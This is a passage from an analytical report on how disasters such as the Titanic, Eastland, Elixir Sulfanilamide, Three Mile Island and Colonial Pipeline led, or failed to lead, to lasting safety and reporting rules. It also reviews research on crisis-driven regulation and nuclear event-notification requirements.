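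In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, an executive of another Great Lakes line, had warned a Senate committee that the bill would make ships top-heavy and probably cause one on the Lakes to capsize. Senators had some reason to discount the warning, since he was a shipowner objecting to an expense, but he was right about how a ship would capsize.

Other evidence counts against putting too much blame on the boats. The Eastland had nearly capsized in July 1904 with about 3,000 people aboard, and it leaned badly on several later occasions. Its ballast tanks had no gauges, so the engineers estimated how much water was in them from how long the pumps had run. In the spring of 1915 the owners laid between 30 and nearly 60 tons of concrete on two of its decks to strengthen rotting wood. The concrete weighed several times as much as the boats and rafts added that July, although it sat lower in the ship.

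The courts reached a different conclusion from Hilton. In 1935 a federal appeal court upheld findings that the ship was seaworthy and that the engineer had caused the accident by mishandling the ballast tanks. But *The Eastland* (FitzHenry, 1935) explained that the judges had to accept those findings if any substantial evidence supported them, and that they were deciding whether the owners could limit what they paid the victims' families. The engineer had died by then, and Hilton considered him a convenient scapegoat. An article in Marine Review soon after the accident suggested that open portholes near the waterline had let in a lot of water once the ship leaned a few degrees.

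Later writers differ on how much of Hilton's case they accept. Christensen, a retired Coast Guard captain, cites his book but attributes the accident to the original design and a series of alterations, including the lifeboats. *What is the "Eastland Phenomena"?*, a popular account by Lochbaum, goes further and says the ship would very likely not have capsized if the Titanic had not sunk. It also wrongly attributes the lifeboats to the SOLAS treaty, which the United States had not ratified. Michael McCarthy, who published a book on the wreck in 2014, told Chicago magazine that when he began his research nobody really knew how it had happened. The lifeboats probably reduced a safety margin that was already dangerously small, but nobody knows whether the ship would have stayed upright that morning without the last 10 to 14 tons.

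Either way, nobody had checked the ship's stability. The inspectors had no authority to demand a test, and one of them told the Secretary of Commerce after the disaster that his staff could not have done the calculations. Within two weeks, Chicago required stability tests on large steamers. In the first test, workers loaded 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each onto the upper decks of the Christopher Columbus and moved them all to one side. The ship leaned 12 degrees and passed. Congress gave supervising inspectors the power to reduce passenger limits in 1917, but took much longer to agree to a central board of naval architects that would approve designs. A test like Chicago's, done before the new boats went aboard, would have cost very little.

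### How a machine took over the watch

Shipowners who had to pay for listening at all hours wanted a cheaper way to do it, and an alarm bell like the one Marconi was testing in 1912 was the obvious candidate. In 1927 an international radio conference in Washington settled on a standard one-minute alarm signal of twelve four-second dashes, each followed by a second of silence. An ordinary Morse dash lasts a fraction of a second, so normal traffic contained nothing like this signal.

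The automatic alarm was a receiver tuned to the distress frequency and connected to a circuit that timed each dash and the gap after it. When three or four in a row were about the right length, it rang bells on the bridge, in the radio room and in the operator's cabin. The tolerances were loose enough for an operator to send the signal by hand while watching a clock. The full signal had twelve dashes, so the alarm could still ring when interference spoiled most of them.

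The bell woke the operator but did not identify the ship in trouble or its position. After sending the alarm signal, the sender was meant to wait about two minutes, if there was time, before transmitting the distress call. The signal and the wait together took about three minutes, which would hardly have mattered on the Titanic but would have used up a fifth of the time the Empress of Ireland had before it sank. The device would have suited the Californian very well, because its only radio operator was asleep when the Titanic called for help.

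A second SOLAS convention, signed in London in May 1929, let ships use an automatic alarm to keep watch while the operator was off duty. It also extended the radio requirement to cargo ships of 1,600 tons and above, which would have included the Californian, at about 6,200 tons. The United States signed but was slow to ratify, and in 1935 the Senate Committee on Commerce faulted the government for falling behind other countries. The committee thought "a very different result might have been expected" if the Morro Castle had complied fully with the convention. The Senate gave its consent the following year. SOLAS 1948 kept the watch and extended the radio requirement to cargo ships of 500 tons and above, the smallest of which could use a radio telephone instead of Morse.

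This flexibility probably helped the duty to last. The American law of 1912 had required two skilled people, but later treaties mainly required continuous listening, so owners could adopt a cheaper method without campaigning against the duty itself. Automatic alarms also brought a new risk, because a faulty receiver can stay silent for days without anyone noticing. The rules therefore required the alarms to give a warning when they broke down.

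Shore stations also kept listening. *All Stations—Distress* (Hersey, 2012) describes the US Coast Guard's station at Long Beach, California, in the early 1950s. Operators there kept a continuous watch on both the Morse and voice distress frequencies, and the station had a direct teletype line to its district's communications centre. A ship's call could therefore reach people whose job was to organise a rescue, even when no other ship was nearby.

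### The modern system and its false alerts

Morse remained the main distress system at sea until satellites replaced it at the end of the twentieth century. In 1988 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, or GMDSS, as an amendment to SOLAS. Governments phased it in from 1993, and it took full effect on 1 February 1999.

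GMDSS includes satellite terminals, floating beacons that transmit a sinking ship's position, and radios with digital selective calling, which sends a coded alert when somebody presses a button. Receivers on ships and ashore pick up the code automatically and sound an alarm. The equipment a ship must carry depends on how far from shore it sails. The system did away with the ship's radio officer, and Hersey notes that the savings helped pay for the new equipment.

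Sending a distress alert became much easier, which helped ships that have only minutes, as the Empress of Ireland did, but it also became much easier to send one by accident. Hersey, who was in charge of the Coast Guard's telecommunications policy, writes that a high rate of false alerts led more than one ship to switch off its digital calling radio, though he does not give the rate. Figures above 90% are often quoted for the share of alerts that are false, but they are rough, partly because one faulty beacon or careless test can set off several alerts. The International Maritime Organization considered the problem serious enough to issue guidelines on avoiding false alerts in 1995, before the system was fully in force.

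A crew that switches off a noisy receiver ends its listening watch, just as Evans did when he hung up his headphones. The law may still require the watch, and an inspector may find the right equipment on board, but nobody will hear the next call. Operators in 1912 missed calls because they were asleep, while later crews switched off their receivers because they had heard too many calls.

The new system also depended on shore stations that its designers did not control. They had assumed that a network of public coast stations would handle digital calls, but those stations began to close just as GMDSS was coming into force. The United States planned a medium-range coverage zone, reaching about 70 nautical miles from shore, but never set it up. When Hersey was writing in 2012, ships had carried the equipment for more than a decade, but the American short-range zone was still not ready and coverage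 near the Arctic was poor.

### How many lives the watch saved

The duty has lasted through two world wars, a change of technology in almost every decade and the disappearance of the radio operator's job, which it was written to govern. Governments could have let it lapse in 1929, 1948 and 1988 but renewed it each time, so they evidently thought it worth the money. This suggests that the watch was useful, but not how useful it was.

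It is much harder to count the lives the watch saved, because the evidence covers radio as a whole. White writes that radio quickly saved thousands of lives at sea, and the lists of rescues published at the time make that easy to believe. The watch accounts for the smaller number of calls that somebody heard only because the law kept a person or a machine listening at that hour. Any list of radio rescues would include the Carpathia's rescue of the Titanic's survivors, but no law required a watch that night, and Harold Cottam heard the call because he was late going to bed.

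The survival figures for the wrecks are not much help either.

| Wreck | Aboard | Share saved | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | 2,201 | 32% | Slow sinking; too few lifeboats; nearest operator asleep |
| Volturno, 1913 | 657 | 79% | Ship stayed afloat overnight; morning call |
| Empress of Ireland, 1914 | 1,477 | 31% | Sank within 15 minutes |
| Vestris, 1928 | About 325 | About two thirds | Overloaded; late call |
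| Morro Castle, 1934 | 548 | 77% | Close to shore; late call; fire spread fast |

Of the two wrecks with the lowest survival, one came before the American watch law and one after. Survival seems to have depended much more on how long people could stay aboard and how close help was than on the law. Five wrecks chosen because they were famous cannot show whether the law saved lives.

Long-run death rates would have a similar problem. Over the same decades, ships gained better bulkheads, more lifeboats, fire detectors and eventually radar, while most ocean passengers moved to aircraft. Any of these changes could have reduced deaths at sea. A better study would take distress calls sent at night before and after the rules changed, use ships' logs to count how many vessels within range heard each one, and estimate how many of those ships could have arrived in time. The long argument over whether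 the Californian could have reached the Titanic in time shows how difficult that estimate is, even for a single ship on a closely studied night.

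## Studies of other disasters: when an accident produces a lasting rule

People cite the Titanic as a precedent because a rule followed it. Sleeping operators also missed the Merida's distress call in 1911, but few people remember or cite that accident. People forget disasters that produced no rule, which makes the link between accidents and rules look stronger than it is.

Suppose that 100 disasters each expose a failure that a law could fix, and that ten of them lead to a lasting law. Somebody who studies only the ten laws will find a disaster behind every one and may conclude that disasters reliably produce laws. A government deciding whether to wait for an accident should instead count all 100 disasters, which puts the chance of a lasting law at one in ten.

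*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) covers nineteenth-century mining accidents and the railway accidents after which governments made safety equipment compulsory. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) describe a standard "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event stirs up the public and elected officials respond with a law. They thought scholars had accepted this story too easily, and complained that it "remains virtually unexamined in empirical and historical analyses" (quoted in Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, *Recalibrating risk*, 2017).

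Balleisen and colleagues edited a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, and they acknowledge choosing mostly cases that led to some change in rules. They list mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as exceptions that perhaps produced no significant change in regulation, though Congress did reorganise the federal disaster agency after Katrina. They also note that the American programme against acid rain passed in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

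### Three theories

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US government, mostly about health and transport policy. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that run more or less separately: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have been refining for years, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A disaster can open a policy window, a short period in which somebody can join the three. There is rarely time to develop a new proposal before the window closes, so Kingdon's theory predicts that the new law will be based on an existing one. It also predicts that some laws will fit the problem badly, because people with a favourite proposal will attach it to whatever problem is in the news.

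Thomas Birkland developed the idea of the focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). In his account, a sudden disaster helps groups that have been losing an argument, because they can now point to visible harm. Groups that favor the status quo then have to explain the harm away or keep the discussion narrow. If no group is already pushing for change, a disaster will bring sympathy and relief money but little pressure for a new rule. Two equally damaging disasters can therefore have very different effects on the law.

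Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein gave a less flattering account in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example. Those who know little about the danger also treat other people's alarm as evidence, and doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Each new expression of concern therefore makes the next one more likely, and activists and companies can start the process deliberately. Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. The national press covered it heavily in the autumn of 1978, and by 1980 about 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on such sites. Congress created the Superfund clean-up programme that year. Kuran and Sunstein predict that governments will respond more strongly to more vivid dangers, spending too much on some risks and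 neglecting others.

The radio watch fits Kingdon's account well because the two-operator bill was already four months old when the Titanic sank. It is a weaker example than the lifeboats of the overreaction Kuran and Sunstein describe, because the watch was cheap and Chamberlain had calmly identified the danger the year before.

### The 1937 elixir and the American drug law

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had safely prescribed for infections as a tablet and a powder. The company's chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was toxic. The 1906 drug law did not require safety tests. More than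 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

The American Medical Association heard of the first deaths on 11 October, identified the poison and put out warnings through newspapers and radio. The company had already sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors, but these only asked for the product back and, like the Titanic's rockets, did not convey that anybody was in danger. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the company send a stronger message and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons the company had distributed.

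The FDA had almost no legal basis for seizing the product. Selling an untested poison as medicine was not an offence, so the agency charged the company with misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If the label had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before the Senate since 1933, and *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* recounts the five-year struggle between interest groups that followed. Ballentine says that by 1937 the groups had settled most of their disagreements but Congress had stalled. President Roosevelt signed the new act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports of deaths. It required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe and to apply to the FDA before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents* (1995), a medical history of the episode,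 describes the agency until then as mainly a policing body that confiscated bad products.

The general bill might well have passed within a year or two without the elixir deaths. But the section on new drugs is hard to explain without them, because its sponsors added it to prevent another such tragedy. Ballentine was writing for the FDA's magazine, and the article portrays the agency very favorably. The FDA's commissioner was already campaigning for a stronger law and used the deaths in that campaign, as both Kingdon and Birkland would expect. Still, the new section addressed the actual failure, since a few tests on animals would have shown that the elixir was deadly.

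The duty also lasted. Under the 1938 act, an FDA reviewer kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market. The news from Europe then helped Congress pass the Drug Amendments of 1962, a pending bill that had grown out of a Senate inquiry into drug prices. The amendments tightened safety review and made manufacturers prove that their drugs worked. Proof of effectiveness was probably a good rule, but the disaster was a weak argument for it, because thalidomide did work as a sedative and its fault was that it was unsafe.

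### Three Mile Island and the regulator's answering service

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Equipment failed, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and nobody was hurt.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported that the plant telephoned the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shortly after 7 a.m. and reached an answering service. The service tried the duty officer and a deputy director at home, but both had left for work. The office learned of the accident when it opened at about 7.45. The failure was nearly the same as on the Californian, where the radio operator was asleep, but here it was the regulator that could not be reached.

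The remedy was also similar. The economist Matthew Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, notes that the NRC began to require immediate notification of events at plants and now keeps an operations centre staffed 24 hours a day. The notification rule came out in February 1980, 11 months after the accident. The remedy went further than the radio watch in one respect, because it specified when a plant had to call as well as providing somebody to call. The 1912 law had no such requirement, so it would not have made the captain of the Morro Castle call for help sooner.

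The NRC could act fairly quickly because it already licensed every plant and needed no new statute. Some of its other reforms began before the accident. In 1977, Congress had authorised inspectors who live near the plants and work there every day, and the NRC expanded the scheme after the accident.

Congress was much more divided. In June 1979 the House rejected, by 235 votes to 147, an amendment to withhold operating licences for plants in states without an approved evacuation plan. In November it voted 254 to 135 against a six-month halt to new construction permits. On the same day it voted 217 to 161 to require the NRC to report which reactors complied with specific safety rules. The House also approved an extra $5 million for training inspectors, by 350 to 10. Members were willing to fund closer supervision but not to halt reactor construction, even though public opposition to new plants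 had risen from 30% to 45% within two months.

### Colonial Pipeline and a duty that has not begun

In May 2021 criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast, and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. Five months earlier, investigators had discovered that Russian spies had entered government and company networks through software made by SolarWinds. Most companies had no duty to tell the federal government about attacks like these.

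A commission appointed by Congress had recommended a national reporting law in March 2020, before either event became known. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) cites both attacks, and later the fear of Russian retaliation over Ukraine, as reasons for the eventual law. President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on 15 March 2022, ten months after the pipeline attack and three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion.

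CIRCIA requires a company to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. But the act left CISA to decide by rule which companies and incidents it covers, and the duty to report does not start until the agency has finished that rule.

CISA published a draft in April 2024, and Congress had given it until October 2025 to finish. The government then moved the date to May 2026 (CyberScoop, 2025). The agency wanted more meetings with industry, and a lapse in its parent department's funding delayed these until June, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The final text went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*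 (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it was still there on 10 November. The White House has often cleared final rules within a few weeks, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. The text is not public, so nobody outside the government knows how much CISA has changed. Five and a half years after the attack, most companies still report to CISA only if they choose to.

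Some of this delay had a purpose. The 2024 draft would have covered roughly 316,000 organisations. Companies complained that its definition of an incident would flood CISA with trivial reports and that it did little to fit in with other reporting rules, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rules together, as quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The complaint about trivial reports is serious, because frequent false alerts harmed the listening watch at sea.

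Governments can still act quickly. Three weeks after the pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration, which already regulated pipelines, used its existing powers to order operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. Like the NRC, it had a known list of companies and the authority to instruct them. CIRCIA, by contrast, had to reach hospitals, banks, water companies and many others at once. It resembles the British wireless clause of 1914 more than the American watch law of 1912 because it left the details to later rules.

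### Disasters that changed little

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The shooting was exceptionally vivid and widely known. Proposals to extend background checks to more gun sales had existed for years, and in polls about nine in ten Americans supported the idea. In April 2013 a bipartisan version failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

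On Kingdon's account, the policy window was wide open, because a draft was ready and the public supported it. This case differed from the others in its opponents, who were well organised, cared intensely and needed only 41 senators to block the bill. The shooting did lead to stricter gun laws within months in Connecticut and New York, where opponents were weaker.

Large oil spills have only sometimes led to lasting rules. The two chambers of Congress had been deadlocked since 1975 over who should pay for spills, and several large ones did not change that. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and 17 months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which has lasted. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people and causing a much larger spill. Live Science's *Disaster Laws* reported that many legislators were bringing back proposals that Congress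 had watered down after the Exxon Valdez, but Congress passed no comprehensive law on drilling safety. Regulators issued new rules for controlling wells in 2016 and loosened them three years later.

| Accident | What existed beforehand | Time to a national rule | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | Two-operator bill | 14 weeks | Renewed in later treaties |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | General drug bill, without the section on new drugs | 8½ months | In force, with later additions |
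| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Inspectors authorised in 1977 | 11 months for the notification rule | In force |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Liability bills since 1975 | 17 months | In force |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Commission's recommendation | 10 months for the act | General duty not yet in force |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Background-check proposals | Senate rejected the bill after 4 months | No federal rule from this bill |

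Most of the accidents in the table are there because they led to something, so the table has the same fault as the popular memory of the Titanic. A fairer test has to start with a list of disasters, or at least of votes, chosen regardless of outcome.

### What the large studies found

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He measured the attention each received in the press and in Congress, and examined the testimony at congressional hearings. A community of scientists and engineers used each new earthquake to ask for better building standards and more research. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so the hearings dealt mostly with relief. After oil spills, the balance of testimony moved towards the industry's critics. Nuclear accidents led to a lot of argument between two organised camps but little legislation.

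This evidence supports the theory well, but it covers only four types of disaster, and Birkland built the theory partly on the same cases. Hearings are also only a measure of attention, since a committee can hold dozens of them without producing a rule.

The broadest test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), covers 85 countries that had signed up to a United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk. Governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and education. The study measures each country's change in policy as its average score for 2011–2015 minus its average for 2007–2011. It compares that change with the number of disasters in the earlier period and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses, each divided by the country's own long-run average. A value of 2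 for deaths means twice as many as usual for that country.

About three quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those that had an unusually bad few years of disasters did not improve more than the others, which is evidence against the idea that disasters drive reform. The correlations between disasters and improvement were very weak and slightly negative, and they stayed that way when the team changed the baseline from 10 years to 20, 30 or 40, or allowed for income, type of hazard and starting score.

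This is strong evidence against a general rule that more disasters bring more reform, but weaker evidence about events like the Titanic. The disaster database includes any event with ten deaths or 100 people affected, so the study mostly measures an accumulation of floods and storms. Australia's fatality score of 2.94, among the highest in the sample, came from 21 deaths. Scores that officials give their own governments can also miss large changes. Japan reported no change after the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident of 2011, yet in 2012 it replaced its nuclear regulator with an independent one. Chile, which like Japan had suffered losses far above its own average, reported one of the largest improvements in the sample. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest studying such pairs in depth, since the size of the disaster cannot explain the difference.

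Kahn looked at individual politicians. His sample was 380 votes on environmental bills in the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen of these came soon after one of five disasters: Love Canal, Three Mile Island, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez. He estimated an equation of roughly this form:

chance of a pro-environment vote = member's usual tendency + average for that year + B × (1 if the bill followed a disaster, 0 if not)

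Members voted on both kinds of bill in the same years, so B measures whether the same people voted greener soon after a disaster. Kahn found that B was about minus 5.4 percentage points; it should be positive if disasters win politicians over. Members were also 2.1 percentage points more likely to miss these votes, compared with a usual absence rate of just under 10%.

Kahn argues that disasters change the bills. The sponsors of post-disaster bills had voted for the environment 73% of the time over their careers, compared with 57% for other sponsors. When he controlled for the sponsor's record, in a slightly smaller sample, the effect of disasters on votes almost disappeared. Environmentalists apparently used the disasters to ask for more, and moderates refused. "Environmental disasters polarize the Congress; they're not uniting Congress," he says in *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood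 of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a summary of the study for the press.

Results varied widely around the average. Members were 15 points more likely than usual to vote for bills about Love Canal and 27 points less likely to vote for those about Chernobyl. Members who took no money from companies became nearly six points more likely to vote for post-disaster bills, but this effect disappeared and then reversed as the corporate share of a member's campaign funds rose.

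Kahn's headline result is easy to overinterpret because he took his votes from the scorecard of an environmental campaign group, which normally leaves out bills that nearly everybody supports. The scorecard therefore omits the 350 to 10 vote for inspectors' training after Three Mile Island. It also omits about half of the eight votes the House held in a single day on the Exxon Valdez, presumably including the last, when the liability bill passed by 375 to 5. The study shows only that disasters do not win over opponents of ambitious proposals. Disasters may still produce laws, and by Kahn's own account all five led to some new regulation.

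*Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies, and Electoral Accountability*, another American study, by Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, found evidence in the opposite direction using federal disaster declarations from 1989 to 2014. Members of Congress whose districts had been hit by a hurricane were more likely to support environmental bills in the following year, and the change persisted. But the effect came mainly from experienced members in safe seats who already had strong environmental records, and they lost votes for it at the next election. Both studies suggest that a disaster makes existing supporters more active but does little to change their opponents' positions.

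### Whether rules made in a crisis are bad rules

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case against crisis lawmaking in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a large accounting fraud the following June. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The act required independent audit committees, stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited, banned most company loans to executives and made chief executives certify the accounts.

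Romano reviewed the existing research on these four measures. Most of it gave little reason to expect that they would prevent fraud or improve performance. She argued that reformers had wanted such rules for years and that Congress, in a hurry before an election, adopted them without asking whether they had anything to do with Enron. She wanted to make them optional for companies. In later work she proposed that financial laws passed in a crisis expire after some years unless Congress renewed them.

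The usual reply is that without a hasty law there would be no law at all. John Coffee of Columbia Law School made this argument most fully in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). In normal times, he argued, investors are numerous and unorganised, while the firms that a rule would restrict are few, well funded and always present. A crisis briefly gives investors the advantage. Afterwards the public loses interest, and the firms work to weaken the law through exemptions and slow implementation. An expiry date would therefore help the industry, because the law would expire when nobody else was paying attention.

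Kahn's figures show how quickly attention fades. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in the 1979–80 Congress and three times in the 1987–88 Congress. New York Times coverage of the disasters fell to almost nothing within three years. CISA took more than two years to publish its draft rule and was still revising it two years later. The affected industries were closely involved throughout.

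A disaster can also draw attention away from other issues, and unrelated bills may suffer as a result. The American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025) summarises work by Ethan Kaplan, Jörg Spenkuch and Haishan Yuan, who found that members of Congress move towards the positions of special-interest donors immediately after natural disasters, when the public is not watching politics.

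Romano and Coffee both think that legislatures respond to crises by passing laws that somebody had already drafted, and that these laws often have faults. They disagree about whether a better version would have passed later, in calmer conditions. The acid rain programme shows that a better law can pass later. The radio watch suggests that this often doesn't happen, at least not soon, since Chamberlain's more patient alternative did not include a second operator on small steamers.

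Romano's criticism applies more strongly to the lifeboats than to the watch. A stability test of the Eastland could have shown the danger before anyone added more boats. A quick, inexpensive check may be enough to catch the worst mistakes in a hurried rule. If so, regulators need not choose between acting during the crisis and waiting for years. Later review is also useful, but Coffee's point suggests that the rule should stay in force during the review. For example, the treaty conferences of 1929 and 1948 changed how ships listened while keeping the duty to listen.

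### Conditions for a lasting rule

The best-supported condition is that somebody had prepared a proposal before the accident. Every rule in the table had at least a partial one. A prepared proposal is not enough by itself, since the background-check bill had one too.

Weak or divided opposition probably matters more than the size of the disaster. Three Mile Island injured nobody but led to several lasting rules, while Sandy Hook led to no federal law. Birkland's comparison and Kahn's results on campaign money both support this. In 1912 many American shipowners were willing to accept the radio watch, and by 1937 the drug industry had settled most of its disputes with the reformers.

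Modest, specific duties are more likely to be adopted than ambitious ones. Kahn's data support this for votes, and the watch, the notification rule and the inspectors' training are examples. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants a reporting duty, which costs a company much less than halting its business. How well such duties work once in force is a separate question.

Whether the duty starts on time seems to depend on who has to settle the details. It started quickly when Congress wrote them into the statute, as in 1912, or when a regulator already had power over a known set of companies, as with nuclear plants and pipelines. It was delayed when a new law left the scope to be decided later, as in Britain in 1914 and with CIRCIA. Four or five cases are limited evidence, but the delays are easy to explain, because the argument over scope continues after the public has stopped following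 it.

None of the large studies measured whether the resulting rules were good. The only evidence on that question comes from single cases, in which it mattered most whether anyone understood the failure before writing the rule. Chamberlain's inspectors knew when operators slept, and FDA chemists knew what was in the elixir. The inspector who let the Eastland carry more passengers did not know how stable the ship was.

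## Experience with mandatory reporting in other industries

The notification rule that American regulators wrote after Three Mile Island has been in force since February 1980, long enough to show how a reporting requirement works over time. Other industries have tried a treaty, a confidential reporting system for pilots, hospital incident forms and an order covering crashes of automated cars. Most of these systems have someone to receive reports. They tend to fail because nobody notices the event, nobody sends a full account of it, or nobody acts on the report.

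### Nuclear plants and deadlines in hours

The first version of the rule listed 12 kinds of significant event. A plant had to telephone the operations centre of the NRC, the nuclear regulator, within an hour of any of them, and the NRC made the duty effective immediately. Later amendments separated emergencies from lesser events and allowed more time for most of the latter. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, from the US government's online code of regulations, gives the deadlines as they stood in July 2026. The main ones are these:

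| Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|
| Straight after telling state and local authorities, and within 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency |
| 1 hour | Operators depart from the plant's licensed operating limits to protect the public |
| 4 hours | The reactor shuts itself down while running, or the company plans a news release about a safety matter |
| 8 hours | Staff find a seriously degraded safety barrier, or the plant loses much of its ability to monitor or communicate in an emergency |

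Detection is easier at a nuclear plant than on a ship, because instruments automatically record a reactor shutting down. A related regulation requires plants to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications, which leaves managers little time to wait and see whether the problem resolves itself.

The plant calls an operations officer at the NRC's headquarters over a dedicated line. If the line is down, the plant must call another way. It must also report a loss of communications within eight hours. This report serves the same purpose as the warning that shipping rules required from a broken automatic alarm, because both alert the listener that the next call may not reach them.

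The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives two reasons for requiring immediate reports: it may have to act at once, or it may need accurate information to answer public concern. The second reason explains why a plant must report a news release. During an event, the plant must also keep reporting, including any behaviour "that is not understood", and must keep a line open to the NRC if asked. NRC staff can therefore question the people at the plant, whereas the Californian's officers had to guess what the Titanic's rockets meant.

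The NRC receives few enough event notifications for people to read them all. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* cites an official estimate of 563 notifications a year, at half an hour each, from power reactors, fuel plants and users of radioactive material. One reason the number is low is that, under the safety-function test, a plant need not report the failure of a single component if a working backup could do the same job.

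Reporting deadlines and a round-the-clock operations centre do not help with damage that nobody has found. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had corroded a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The previous autumn the operating company had assured the NRC that its inspections were adequate, and the NRC let it delay a shutdown. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency, and agreed to pay $28 million.

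It is also hard to tell how much the telephone calls have improved safety. No American power reactor has had a worse accident since Three Mile Island in 1979, but operators' training, control rooms and inspection all improved over the same years. The evidence that the reporting system works is mostly that the calls come in and someone answers them.

The nuclear industry has been trying to shorten the list of events it must report. In August 2018 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to abolish every non-emergency notice. The agency's staff agreed to drop six, including the notice that a plant had lost its emergency communications. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* argued that some of these events mattered little to safety, while others needed no prompt action or would be reported to the agency another way.

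According to the draft analysis, plant owners would save about $4.0 million in running costs, before discounting, over the remaining 1,431 reactor-years of operation, or roughly $2,800 per reactor per year. Cutting back on required reports can be sensible, as the false alerts at sea showed, and the NRC had already dropped several categories in earlier amendments. But such a small saving is a weak reason to stop requiring reports of communications failures.

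In 2025 the NRC folded the plan into a much wider rewrite of its rules, which President Trump had ordered. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the September 2026 proposal would "update" non-emergency reporting and reduce routine paperwork. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) had scheduled that proposal for May and the final rule for 23 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter questioning whether the agency had properly examined how 27 such rulemakings together would affect safety.

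A separate licensing framework for newer reactors in the eCFR lets plants send four- and eight-hour reports by other channels, provided they confirm that the NRC has received them. This looks like an improvement. What happened to the Mesaba's ice warning suggests that confirmation matters more than the channel.

### The treaty after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. Five months later, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force on 27 October 1986.

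The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a country to notify the IAEA and any state that may be affected "forthwith" if an accident could send a significant radioactive release across a border. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then any data that would help others protect their people. Every member names a contact point, which must be available continuously, as must the IAEA's own. This requirement is the closest thing in nuclear safety to the radio watch, and the IAEA runs exercises to check that the contact points answer.

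The rest of the treaty is looser. It requires governments to report "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and it has no penalty for failing to report. Each government also judges for itself whether a release is significant enough to report, even though reporting it will embarrass that government.

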